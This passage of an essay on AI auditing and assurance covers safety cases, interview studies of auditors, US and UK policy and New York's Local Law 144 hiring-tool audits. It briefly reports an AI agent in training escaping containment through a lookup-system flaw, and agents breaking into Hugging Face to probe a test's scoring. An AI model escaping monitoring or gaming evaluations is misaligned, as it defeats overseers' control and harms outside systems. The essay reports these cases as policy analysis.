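An incident on 20 September shows how such a claim can fail. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the work for about two and a half hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. OpenAI can now halt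 a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Since a fast halt is little use if nobody notices the escape, a safety case would need evidence for the detection as well as the halt.

The review also lacks the independence that accountants require. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders could reject the group's recommendations on safeguards. Outside parties test the most capable models before public release, but staff are already using them by then.

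### Claims about safety and claims about fairness

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (2024) similarly has developers argue that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. People who disagree about politics can usually agree that an explosion or a stolen database is a harm, so they argue mostly about how likely it is and how much risk to accept. But they can agree on every number for the hiring tool and still disagree about whether it is fair.

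Safety claims involve values too, since someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. But engineers in some industries have agreed on limits. Raji and colleagues cite a maximum failure probability of one in a billion per hour of use for critical aerospace systems. Making an aircraft safer also benefits everyone on board, whereas a company that equalises one error rate may have to make another less equal.

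For frontier AI, the harder problem is getting evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI models are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Last month's tests may therefore be weak evidence about the next model. The hiring company can estimate its error rates from 2,000 applicants and wait for another round if the margin of error is too wide, but OpenAI cannot measure how often its containment fails in this way, because it would have to let models escape repeatedly.

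## Why the field turned to standards and audit

Companies and governments took up audits and assurance even though somebody still has to choose the criteria. There are five main explanations, and each leads to a testable prediction.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Assurance answered the criticisms of principles and design processes | Audits supply what critics found missing, such as outside scrutiny and published results |
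| Companies expected laws | They buy the checks that a coming law will require, and lose interest if legislators delay or drop it |
| Auditors, consultants and software sellers gained a market | Sellers promote audits before buyers ask for them, and favour tests they can repeat cheaply |
| Accounting and safety engineering offered ready-made institutions | AI audits copy the stages, roles and reports of those fields, even where they fit badly |
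| Public failures created demand for outside checks | Demand rises after scandals, most of all at the companies involved |

These explanations are usually hard to separate. A scandal may prompt a bill, the bill gives consultants a service to sell, and the consultants copy their methods from accounting. Dated sales records would be the best evidence, because they would show whether companies bought audits before or after a scandal or bill. Audit firms have little reason to publish such records, so interviews with auditors are the next best evidence.

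### What auditors said about their clients

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez conducted what was then the largest interview study of AI ethics auditors. Between April and August 2022 they invited 100 auditors and interviewed 34, from 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies and five audited their own systems. Thirteen of the 23 were start-ups.

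Interviewees mentioned regulation more than any other motive, in 104 of their 324 remarks about why companies seek audits. The EU AI Act, then still a draft, came up far more often than any other law, and one auditor expected it to be "a massive driver". Reputation came second, with 69 remarks. An American auditor said clients usually started after public outrage over a newly revealed risk.

These counts support both explanations, expected laws and public failures, but at least 151 remarks, nearly half, were about other motives. A Spanish auditor said that all his clients were motivated by both conviction and concern for their brand. An auditor in Singapore said that companies that began out of fear of regulators or the press soon cared whether their models were good enough to use. Others credited one or two senior leaders who believed in the work.

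The interviewees were describing other people's motives, and most of the interviewees sold audits. A seller who tells clients that a law is coming will probably remember the law as the clients' reason for buying. But not all of the interviewees gave the law as the reason. One American auditor pointed out that companies still made very little effort to comply with the EU's data protection law years after it passed, and she expected AI rules to put no real pressure on them for several years.

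The audits took from a few weeks to more than a year. Some auditors examined a company's policies and development processes, some tested individual algorithms, and some did both. The auditors spent most of their effort on identifying risks and checking models, often with statistical tests for bias. Schiff and colleagues found that the audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability at the expense of other principles. Several auditors also built improved models for their clients, but let the clients choose between accuracy and fairness.

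The audits lacked much of what critics had asked for. The auditors talked mostly to technical and risk staff and rarely to the public or to vulnerable groups. They wrote their final reports almost entirely for the client, rather than for people affected by the system, such as rejected job applicants. Many had no specific measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some had not thought about the question before the interview. Clients often could not say where their data came from or who had made past decisions, and a British auditor said her clients were "nowhere near ready" for an audit.

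Critics had complained that companies consulted few of the people affected and published little about their choices, and the audits of 2022 mostly had the same faults. This is evidence against the idea that companies bought audits because audits answered those criticisms. The criticisms better explain why researchers such as Raji and colleagues proposed auditing. Schiff and colleagues consider it too early to call the practice a failure, and describe a transitional period in which auditors were still turning vague rules into working methods.

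### Companies that sell assurance

Some of the software companies in the study charged a subscription for tools that test for bias, privacy or explainability. Outside auditors often combined auditing with consulting and hoped that one job would lead to another. Sellers like these have a reason to prefer a test they can run for every client over a slow discussion with job applicants, which could explain why the audits were so narrow. Schiff and colleagues instead suggest that the audits were narrow because laws and draft laws emphasised the same technical risks. We cannot tell from the interviews which mattered more.

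Kazim and Koshiyama have a stake in this market because they founded Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. The company's website offers a demonstration of its "industry-leading AI governance platform" next to its summary of *AI Assurance Processes*.

Their stake is a good reason to check what they say about the third phase. If the field has moved on to assurance, a company that still relies on a list of principles looks out of date and may want to buy assurance. But the stake does not make their account false. Anyone can check the dates of the principles, design guides and standards, and Ayling and Chapman, two researchers at the University of Southampton, put them in much the same order. Kazim and Koshiyama may also have founded their company because they already believed that AI needed outside checks. Their stake matters most for the claim that the field now needs assurance,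 which is a judgement that the dates can't confirm.

In its summary, *AI Assurance Processes* also predicts that the way assurance matures will probably depend on the reach of regulation. On this point, the founders of an assurance company agreed with most of the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed.

### Britain's plans for an assurance industry

In its December 2021 roadmap, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation gave two reasons for promoting AI assurance. Assurance would help people judge whether AI systems were trustworthy, and it could become a significant industry in which Britain's strength in legal and professional services would be an advantage.

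The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published on 3 September, gives much the same reasons and adds market figures. In the foreword Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, argues that assurance builds confidence in AI, which leads companies to invest in it and so helps the economy grow. The department counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market and estimated that they added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought this figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country dealt with the barriers to wider use of AI.

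The market would have to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years to reach that figure. The total is also a poor measure of independent checking, because third-party assurance firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

The roadmap is good evidence that the government wanted an assurance industry, but weaker evidence about why companies would buy its services. It also ties assurance to two aims that can conflict. An auditor who persuades a client to withdraw a faulty tool has done useful work, but has also reduced the use of AI, at least for a while. A minister could rightly reply that nobody will trust auditors who never fail anything, but building that trust means accepting fewer sales at first.

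### Auditing as an answer to distrust

Auditing was spreading long before AI ethics began. In his 1990s book *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. It covered medicine, teaching, technology and the environment as well as company accounts. Power attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control.

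He argues that distrust leads to audits, which then multiply. People who no longer trust a profession to govern itself want someone to check it, but they can't watch every operation or lesson. They send an auditor, who can't do that either and so checks the organisation's records and internal controls. The organisation then keeps more records for the auditor. If something still goes wrong, people tend to blame a weak audit and ask for a stricter one, so failures can lead to more auditing. The book's subtitle calls audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people without revealing much about the work itself.

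Scandals alone do not explain why people who distrust a hiring tool so often get an audit, when they could demand a ban, a licensing system for developers or a vote for job applicants. One reason is that an audit lets the company keep selling its product. Another is that accountants already had trained staff, professional rules and clients who were used to paying them.

Schiff and colleagues found that AI ethics audits follow the financial audit's stages of planning, performing and reporting, but almost any inspection has those stages, so this by itself is weak evidence of borrowing. A case where the borrowed method did not fit is better evidence. An internal auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness, measure it, and then say which systems were fair, much as an accountant checks a company's figures against accounting rules. He abandoned the idea after some reading. AI auditors have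 no agreed measure of fairness comparable to accountants' detailed rules on when a sale counts as revenue. Safety engineering is the clearer source for some other methods, including OpenAI's safety cases.

One objection to Power's thesis is that the word "audit" covers too many different things. Doctors reviewing one another's cases and accountants checking a company's books both count as evidence for it, and each new activity included under the word makes the trend look more powerful. Some of these checks are also much more than rituals. The hiring company, for example, may not know about the gap in its false positive rates until an auditor reports it.

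Economists have a simpler explanation for checks of that kind. Shareholders cannot watch a company's managers all day, so an auditor's information is worth the fee. An employer who cannot see inside a hiring tool might similarly pay for an audit, even if no scandal or law forced it to. On this view, auditing spreads because it is useful to whoever pays for it, which would also explain why applicants, who don't pay, seldom see the results.

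Power's later work allows that audits can be useful. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) explains how auditing keeps expanding, but argues that it does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may strengthen them. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) uses this model to answer critics and treats the audit trail as something that shapes an organisation. A developer who has to record why she chose the minimum score for an interview may think harder about the choice, or she may just learn to write reasons that auditors accept.

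### American proposals and the White House Accord

The United States has few binding AI laws, so it offers a partial test of whether companies want audits because they expect laws. *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that about 9% of the state AI bills the forum tracked became law that year, and that most of those laws concerned government use of AI or public investment rather than duties on industry. The test is imperfect because a company that sells nationwide has to follow even one state's law, and the EU's law covers American companies that sell in Europe.

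Interest in outside checks still grew. Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, wanted states to set up voluntary panels to test and certify AI, with some legal protection for companies that took part. In October 2025, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that SB 813, a California bill of this kind, had not passed during the session and that Fathom would try again. In June 2026, two California legislators, Jerry McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, amended SB 813 and another bill, AB 1405, to work together (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026). By August, members of Congress were also proposing outside auditors for advanced models. *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

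In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, surveyed the year's state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. It says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

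A companion article, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. If the legal protection in Fathom's plan extended to hiring tools, for example, a company could have its tool's recommendations certified as reliable and then use the certificate in court against suitable applicants whom the tool had rejected.

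The federal government preferred voluntary checks. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They finished it by the 1 August deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September.

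On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

1. The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. It should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
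2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the staff and the auditors, receives their reports, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Only the first layer deals directly with the model. In the other three, people check the controls or oversee those who do, much as one would expect from Power's thesis. The accord also closely resembles the financial controls of a listed company, which has internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. This resemblance is so specific that it supports the explanation from ready-made institutions better than the three stages of an audit do.

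The accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows that the measures may one day become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so an outside auditor may at first have to rely mostly on each company's own idea of a working control.

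Public failures explain the timing best. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment, and the accord's wording on hacking addresses that problem. Earlier in September Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", as Lau and colleagues note. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that at the signing Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. However, companies may also accept voluntary audits to keep stricter laws away, in which case the expectation of those laws would be part of the cause even if they never passed.

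The accountancy profession quickly offered its services. In October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, introduced a joint assurance certification. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. In November Megan Duggan (2026), a partner at EY, one of the largest audit firms, explained the accord to company directors in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*.

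These two events came after the accord, which suggests that sellers were responding to demand as well as creating it, although the AICPA and AIUC had probably been preparing their certification for some time. "Business risk" is also narrower than ethical risk. A gap in the hiring tool's false positive rates is a business risk if it could lead to a lawsuit or drive away customers. If neither is likely, the gap may pose no risk to the business, however unfair it is to applicants.

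### Why checks, and why audits

Public failures and expected laws best explain why companies wanted somebody to check their AI, and the example of accounting best explains why those checks became audits. Commercial interest probably sped up the change and narrowed the audits to what sellers could measure, but it explains less well why the change began, because buyers already had their own reasons to want their AI checked. The wish to answer critics of principles and design processes mattered more to researchers than to the companies that paid for the audits.

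The EU's postponement of its requirements for recruitment tools could show how much the demand for audits depends on expected laws. If the makers of these tools buy audits mainly to prepare for the law, many should have put off their orders. But the postponement came in the same month as the news of the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have increased orders. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing makers of recruitment tools with companies whose software the law does not class as high-risk. Both groups would have read the same news, but only the makers of recruitment tools gained extra time, so a fall in orders among them alone would suggest that the postponement caused it.

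## Whether assurance answers the earlier criticisms

Supporters of assurance could reply to the earlier criticisms that fixed criteria turn vague and conflicting principles into tests with definite answers, and that outside auditors relieve engineers of ethical judgements they are badly placed to make. The hiring tool is a simple way to test both claims. There is also evidence from practice, because New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of such tools since July 2023.

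### One tool and two honest auditors

In the larger round of recruitment, the tool recommended 50% of the applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.40, far below the 0.80 required by the four-fifths rule (the 80% rule from the first example). An auditor who used this rule would fail the tool, but one who required recommendations to be equally reliable for both groups would pass it, even though both were honest and did the arithmetic correctly.

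| Criterion | Group A | Group B | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower recommendation rate is at least four-fifths of the higher | 50% | 20% | Fail |
| Recommended applicants are equally likely to be suitable | 80% | 80% | Pass |
| The tool misses the same share of suitable applicants | 20% | 20% | Pass |
| The tool recommends the same share of unsuitable applicants | 20% | 5% | Fail |

The company could not easily satisfy both auditors. A group's recommendation rate equals *p* × (1 − FNR)/PPV, where *p* is the base rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the positive predictive value. If FNR and PPV are the same in both groups, they cancel, and the ratio of the recommendation rates equals the ratio of the base rates, 0.2/0.5 = 0.40. A tool that meets the two middle criteria can therefore pass the four-fifths rule only if the lower base rate is at least four-fifths of the higher.

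The choice of criterion decides who gets an interview. To pass without changing its recommendations from group A, the company would have to recommend 400 people from group B, where only 200 are suitable, so at least half of those recommendations would be wrong. It could instead cut its recommendations from A to 250, but it would then miss at least half of the 500 suitable people there.

A fixed criterion removes ambiguity, because once the company and the auditor have agreed on one, anyone with the records can check the finding. But it settles the conflict between measures of fairness only by giving one measure priority, and somebody still has to justify that choice.

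Research on auditing has not settled the matter either. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) reviewed 93 studies published before March 2022. About nine in ten discussed justice and fairness, but they shared no single definition, and some cited a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions. Many distinguished group fairness from individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar results. An auditor checking for individual fairness would look for two applicants with nearly identical records but different recommendations. None of the four criteria in the table would reveal such a pair.

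Laine and colleagues found no clear definition of non-maleficence. Authors who used the term mostly wrote about bias, accountability or security. Dignity, solidarity and sustainability were absent from all 93 studies, although all three appear in Jobin and colleagues' survey of principles. Some of these omissions are harmless, since a paper about detecting bias in a search engine need not discuss solidarity. But they suggest that researchers tend to leave out principles that are hard to measure when they turn to audits.

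### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool in hiring must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool.

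The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. Two employers could therefore use the same software, with only one needing an audit.

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. If a tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If it scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead. The hiring tool's impact ratio for group B would be 0.40.

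In Local Law 144, the council chose what to compare but set no minimum acceptable ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Even with this formula, the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The rules also allow an audit to exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the audit discloses the exclusion.

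In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits under the law that they could find up to November 2024. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor always divides by the highest rate. Auditors had disagreed about which group to use for comparison.

Suppose ten people from a third group, C, also apply for the job and the tool recommends six of them. C has the highest rate, 60%, so B's ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.33. But auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If the auditor drops C completely, B's ratio is 0.40 again. If the auditor compares every group with A but still reports a ratio for C, that ratio is 1.2.

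Another weakness of the ratio for scoring tools is that employers choose their own cut-offs. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the share of each group above the median reveals little about who gets an interview.

### Published audits and missing ones

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 Cornell University students in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

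These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

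The published audits were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule, though the tools in the published audits may have been fairer. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

A year later, Gerchick and colleagues found less favorable results, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their 116 audits. The two figures count different things, since an audit can report dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be included in the 53%. Still, some employers clearly published unwelcome results.

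Missing data was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and *x* further applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

With 100 such applicants, the rate for group B in the hiring example could be from 18% to 27%. Its impact ratio would be between 0.36 and 0.55, so the tool would fail the four-fifths rule anywhere in that range. For the ten people in group C, the rate could be from 5% to 96%, so the audit provides almost no information about them. Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. Gerchick and her co-authors acknowledge that this assumption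 is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Holistic AI, the company that Kazim and Koshiyama founded, produced about a fifth of the audit reports. Wright and colleagues note that its audit for the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity.

Researchers could not demand records from employers that disclosed nothing, but public officials had more power to investigate. New York State's Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which also performs bias audits under the law. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city department examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations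 among the same companies. The Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, and that its handling of complaints was inadequate.

The department has promised to be more active. The law firm WilmerHale's note to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), predicts tougher enforcement across all the department's work under its commissioner, Sam Levine. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Nobody has yet shown whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, and Wright and her co-authors argue that null compliance makes it impossible to know.

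### Whether auditors are better placed than engineers

The case against engineers as ethical judges was that they often lack competence, authority or independence. Auditors need all three as well.

*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews with at least 15 people who worked on audits under Local Law 144 or knew how the city had drafted it. The interviewees found the calculation easy but the data hard to get. Many employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, and the companies that sold the tools were sometimes reluctant to share what they had. Some auditors guessed these from applicants' names, which the law prohibits. One recalled a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split, which makes the ratio meaningless because it depends on how many people from each group applied.

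Better training could prevent such mistakes, but auditors also have to make ethical judgements. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes how BABL AI, an auditing firm, audits tools under Local Law 144. Besides the impact ratio, its criteria require the client to put someone in charge of the risk of bias, assess that risk, and justify what it counts as a good outcome for a candidate, such as an interview or a job offer. The auditor decides whether the reasons are good enough, which is the kind of decision that critics did not trust engineers to make. None of the main criteria sets a minimum ratio, so the hiring company could pass with 0.40 if it had disclosed the figure and dealt with the risk properly.

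Auditors have little authority. Under Local Law 144, nobody has to act on a bad result, and an auditor has no better claim than a developer to decide which error is worse for applicants. An elected council has a better claim, and New York's council made part of that decision by choosing the comparison audits must make. But according to Groves, lobbying by large employers and software vendors narrowed the definition of the tools covered and moved the duties from vendors to employers. A vendor can therefore keep selling a biased tool without breaking this law.

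An auditor's independence depends largely on who pays, who sets the scope and who sees the report. Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped to build, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the companies involved, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Lam and colleagues accept this arrangement if strict safeguards exist, and point out that financial auditors work the same way. The possible safeguards they list include legal liability for false assurance, a ban on selling other services to the same client, and letting the government choose the auditor.

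An experiment that Wright and colleagues cite suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and her co-authors assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. Officials could recheck impact ratios in the same way, so a similar scheme might well improve the audits in New York, though it would not help anyone choose between two measures of fairness.

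The scope of an audit can matter as much as the fee. Avani Desai complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or saying who is qualified to carry them out. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the risk is real. The hiring company, for example, could keep the ratio of 0.40 out of the report by excluding it from the audit's scope.

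Confidentiality agreements keep most audit results private, according to Lam and her co-authors, who want auditors to publish at least whether each criterion was met. Even published audits may not be written for job applicants. One interviewee, whose company prepared employers for audits, told Groves that the company could not be expected to serve the needs of both candidates and clients.

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face shows what access and publication can add. In its August 2026 report, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The victims could hardly have established this from the break-in alone. Because METR published its findings, people outside both companies could also question them. But METR was investigating a known failure at OpenAI's invitation, not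 auditing against a stated criterion. The later dispute over three researchers' dealings with METR suggests that such access depends heavily on the company's consent.

So outside auditors do not solve the problem of engineers judging ethics. They can be more independent than engineers, especially if the client does not choose them, but they have no special authority to decide what is fair, and their competence varies. Somebody must also check the auditors, a problem that Lam and her co-authors, borrowing from Michael Power, call the "regress of mistrust". In New York, auditors checked the tools, a city department checked the employers, the state Comptroller checked the department, and academics examined the audits.

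### An ethics-based audit at AstraZeneca

The audits in New York concentrate on one statistic. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* describes a much broader audit at AstraZeneca, the drug company. Mökander and Floridi observed meetings there for 12 months and interviewed 18 people as the company prepared for the audit and went through it in late 2021. The auditors, from an outside professional services firm, compared the company's practices with the ethics principles it had published a year earlier. They reviewed how it governed AI in general and then examined selected projects in depth.

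The work took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. It consisted of interviewing people and reading documents. Nobody tested a model, reviewed code or examined a dataset in detail, which surprised some of the staff. One participant in the study did not see what the exercise had to do with AI.

Much of the difficulty was organisational. Staff disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical methods. AstraZeneca eventually listed examples of systems its rules covered instead of defining AI strictly. It had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to choose which projects to audit. Researchers who worked with patients thought of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. When a supplier had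 built a system, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the data behind it.

The audit still seems to have done some good. It prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and encouraged business units to set up ways of following them. The auditors asked open questions instead of using a yes-or-no checklist, and the most useful discussions were about how to measure qualities such as fairness. This supports the hope that an audit can make people think about a choice they would otherwise make by default.

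Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the obstacles to auditing, and did not measure whether any AI system behaved better afterwards. They say that an audit without technical tests cannot verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. The funding is a reason for some caution about the benefits they report, but less about the obstacles, which do not make the company look good.

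### Audit washing

Critics worry that companies will use audits, as some have used ethics principles, to look responsible without changing their conduct. This "audit washing" need not involve a false statement. For example, the hiring company could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had examined its tool, and many readers would take this to mean that the tool was fair.

Some of the New York audits fit the charge well. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of invented applicants with randomly generated scores, and test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The law allows test data when an employer has too little of its own, but random scores don't measure how a tool treats people. The law also allows several employers to pool their data, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

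Some claims about the audits went further than the evidence. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not report how many people were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had passed even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on any point.

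None of this proves intent to deceive, since haste and inexperience can produce the same results. But an applicant who trusts a worthless audit is misled either way. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, warns that without established good practice, a claim that someone has audited a system may do more harm than good by creating a false sense of security. He also concludes that well-designed audits help organisations find and reduce some ethical risks.

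One reply to the charge is that an audit can expose the criterion behind a claim. A company that calls its tool fair could mean almost anything, but critics can dispute a published ratio of 0.40. The evidence supports this reply when the results are public. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and her co-authors collected included a figure below the four-fifths guideline, and readers could see it. However, Local Law 144 makes every employer report the same measure, so its audits need not show which measure an employer cares about. AstraZeneca's audit also exposed assumptions, but only to the auditors and people inside the company.

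Audits also create a record that other people can check later. Gerchick and her co-authors could criticise the random scores and calculate the effect of missing data only because the audits were public. But employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and preserving the rest. They recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on a public website.

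The reply that audits make false claims costly has much less support. In principle, a company that publishes a specific claim risks a fine or a lawsuit if the claim is false. But Gerchick and her co-authors knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote in 2025. The risk fell mostly on employers who told the truth. A person with experience at a software vendor told Groves that everybody was scared to publish a ratio below 0.8, because it was "basically grounds for a lawsuit".

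The hiring company would therefore have a financial reason to hide its figure of 0.40. The fine for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year according to Wright and colleagues, who note that a discrimination case can cost far more. Raising the fine would change this only if the city could find employers that don't publish an audit. A public website of audits would not reveal an employer that never commissioned one, so Groves wants regulators to be able to inspect companies and demand details of the AI they use.
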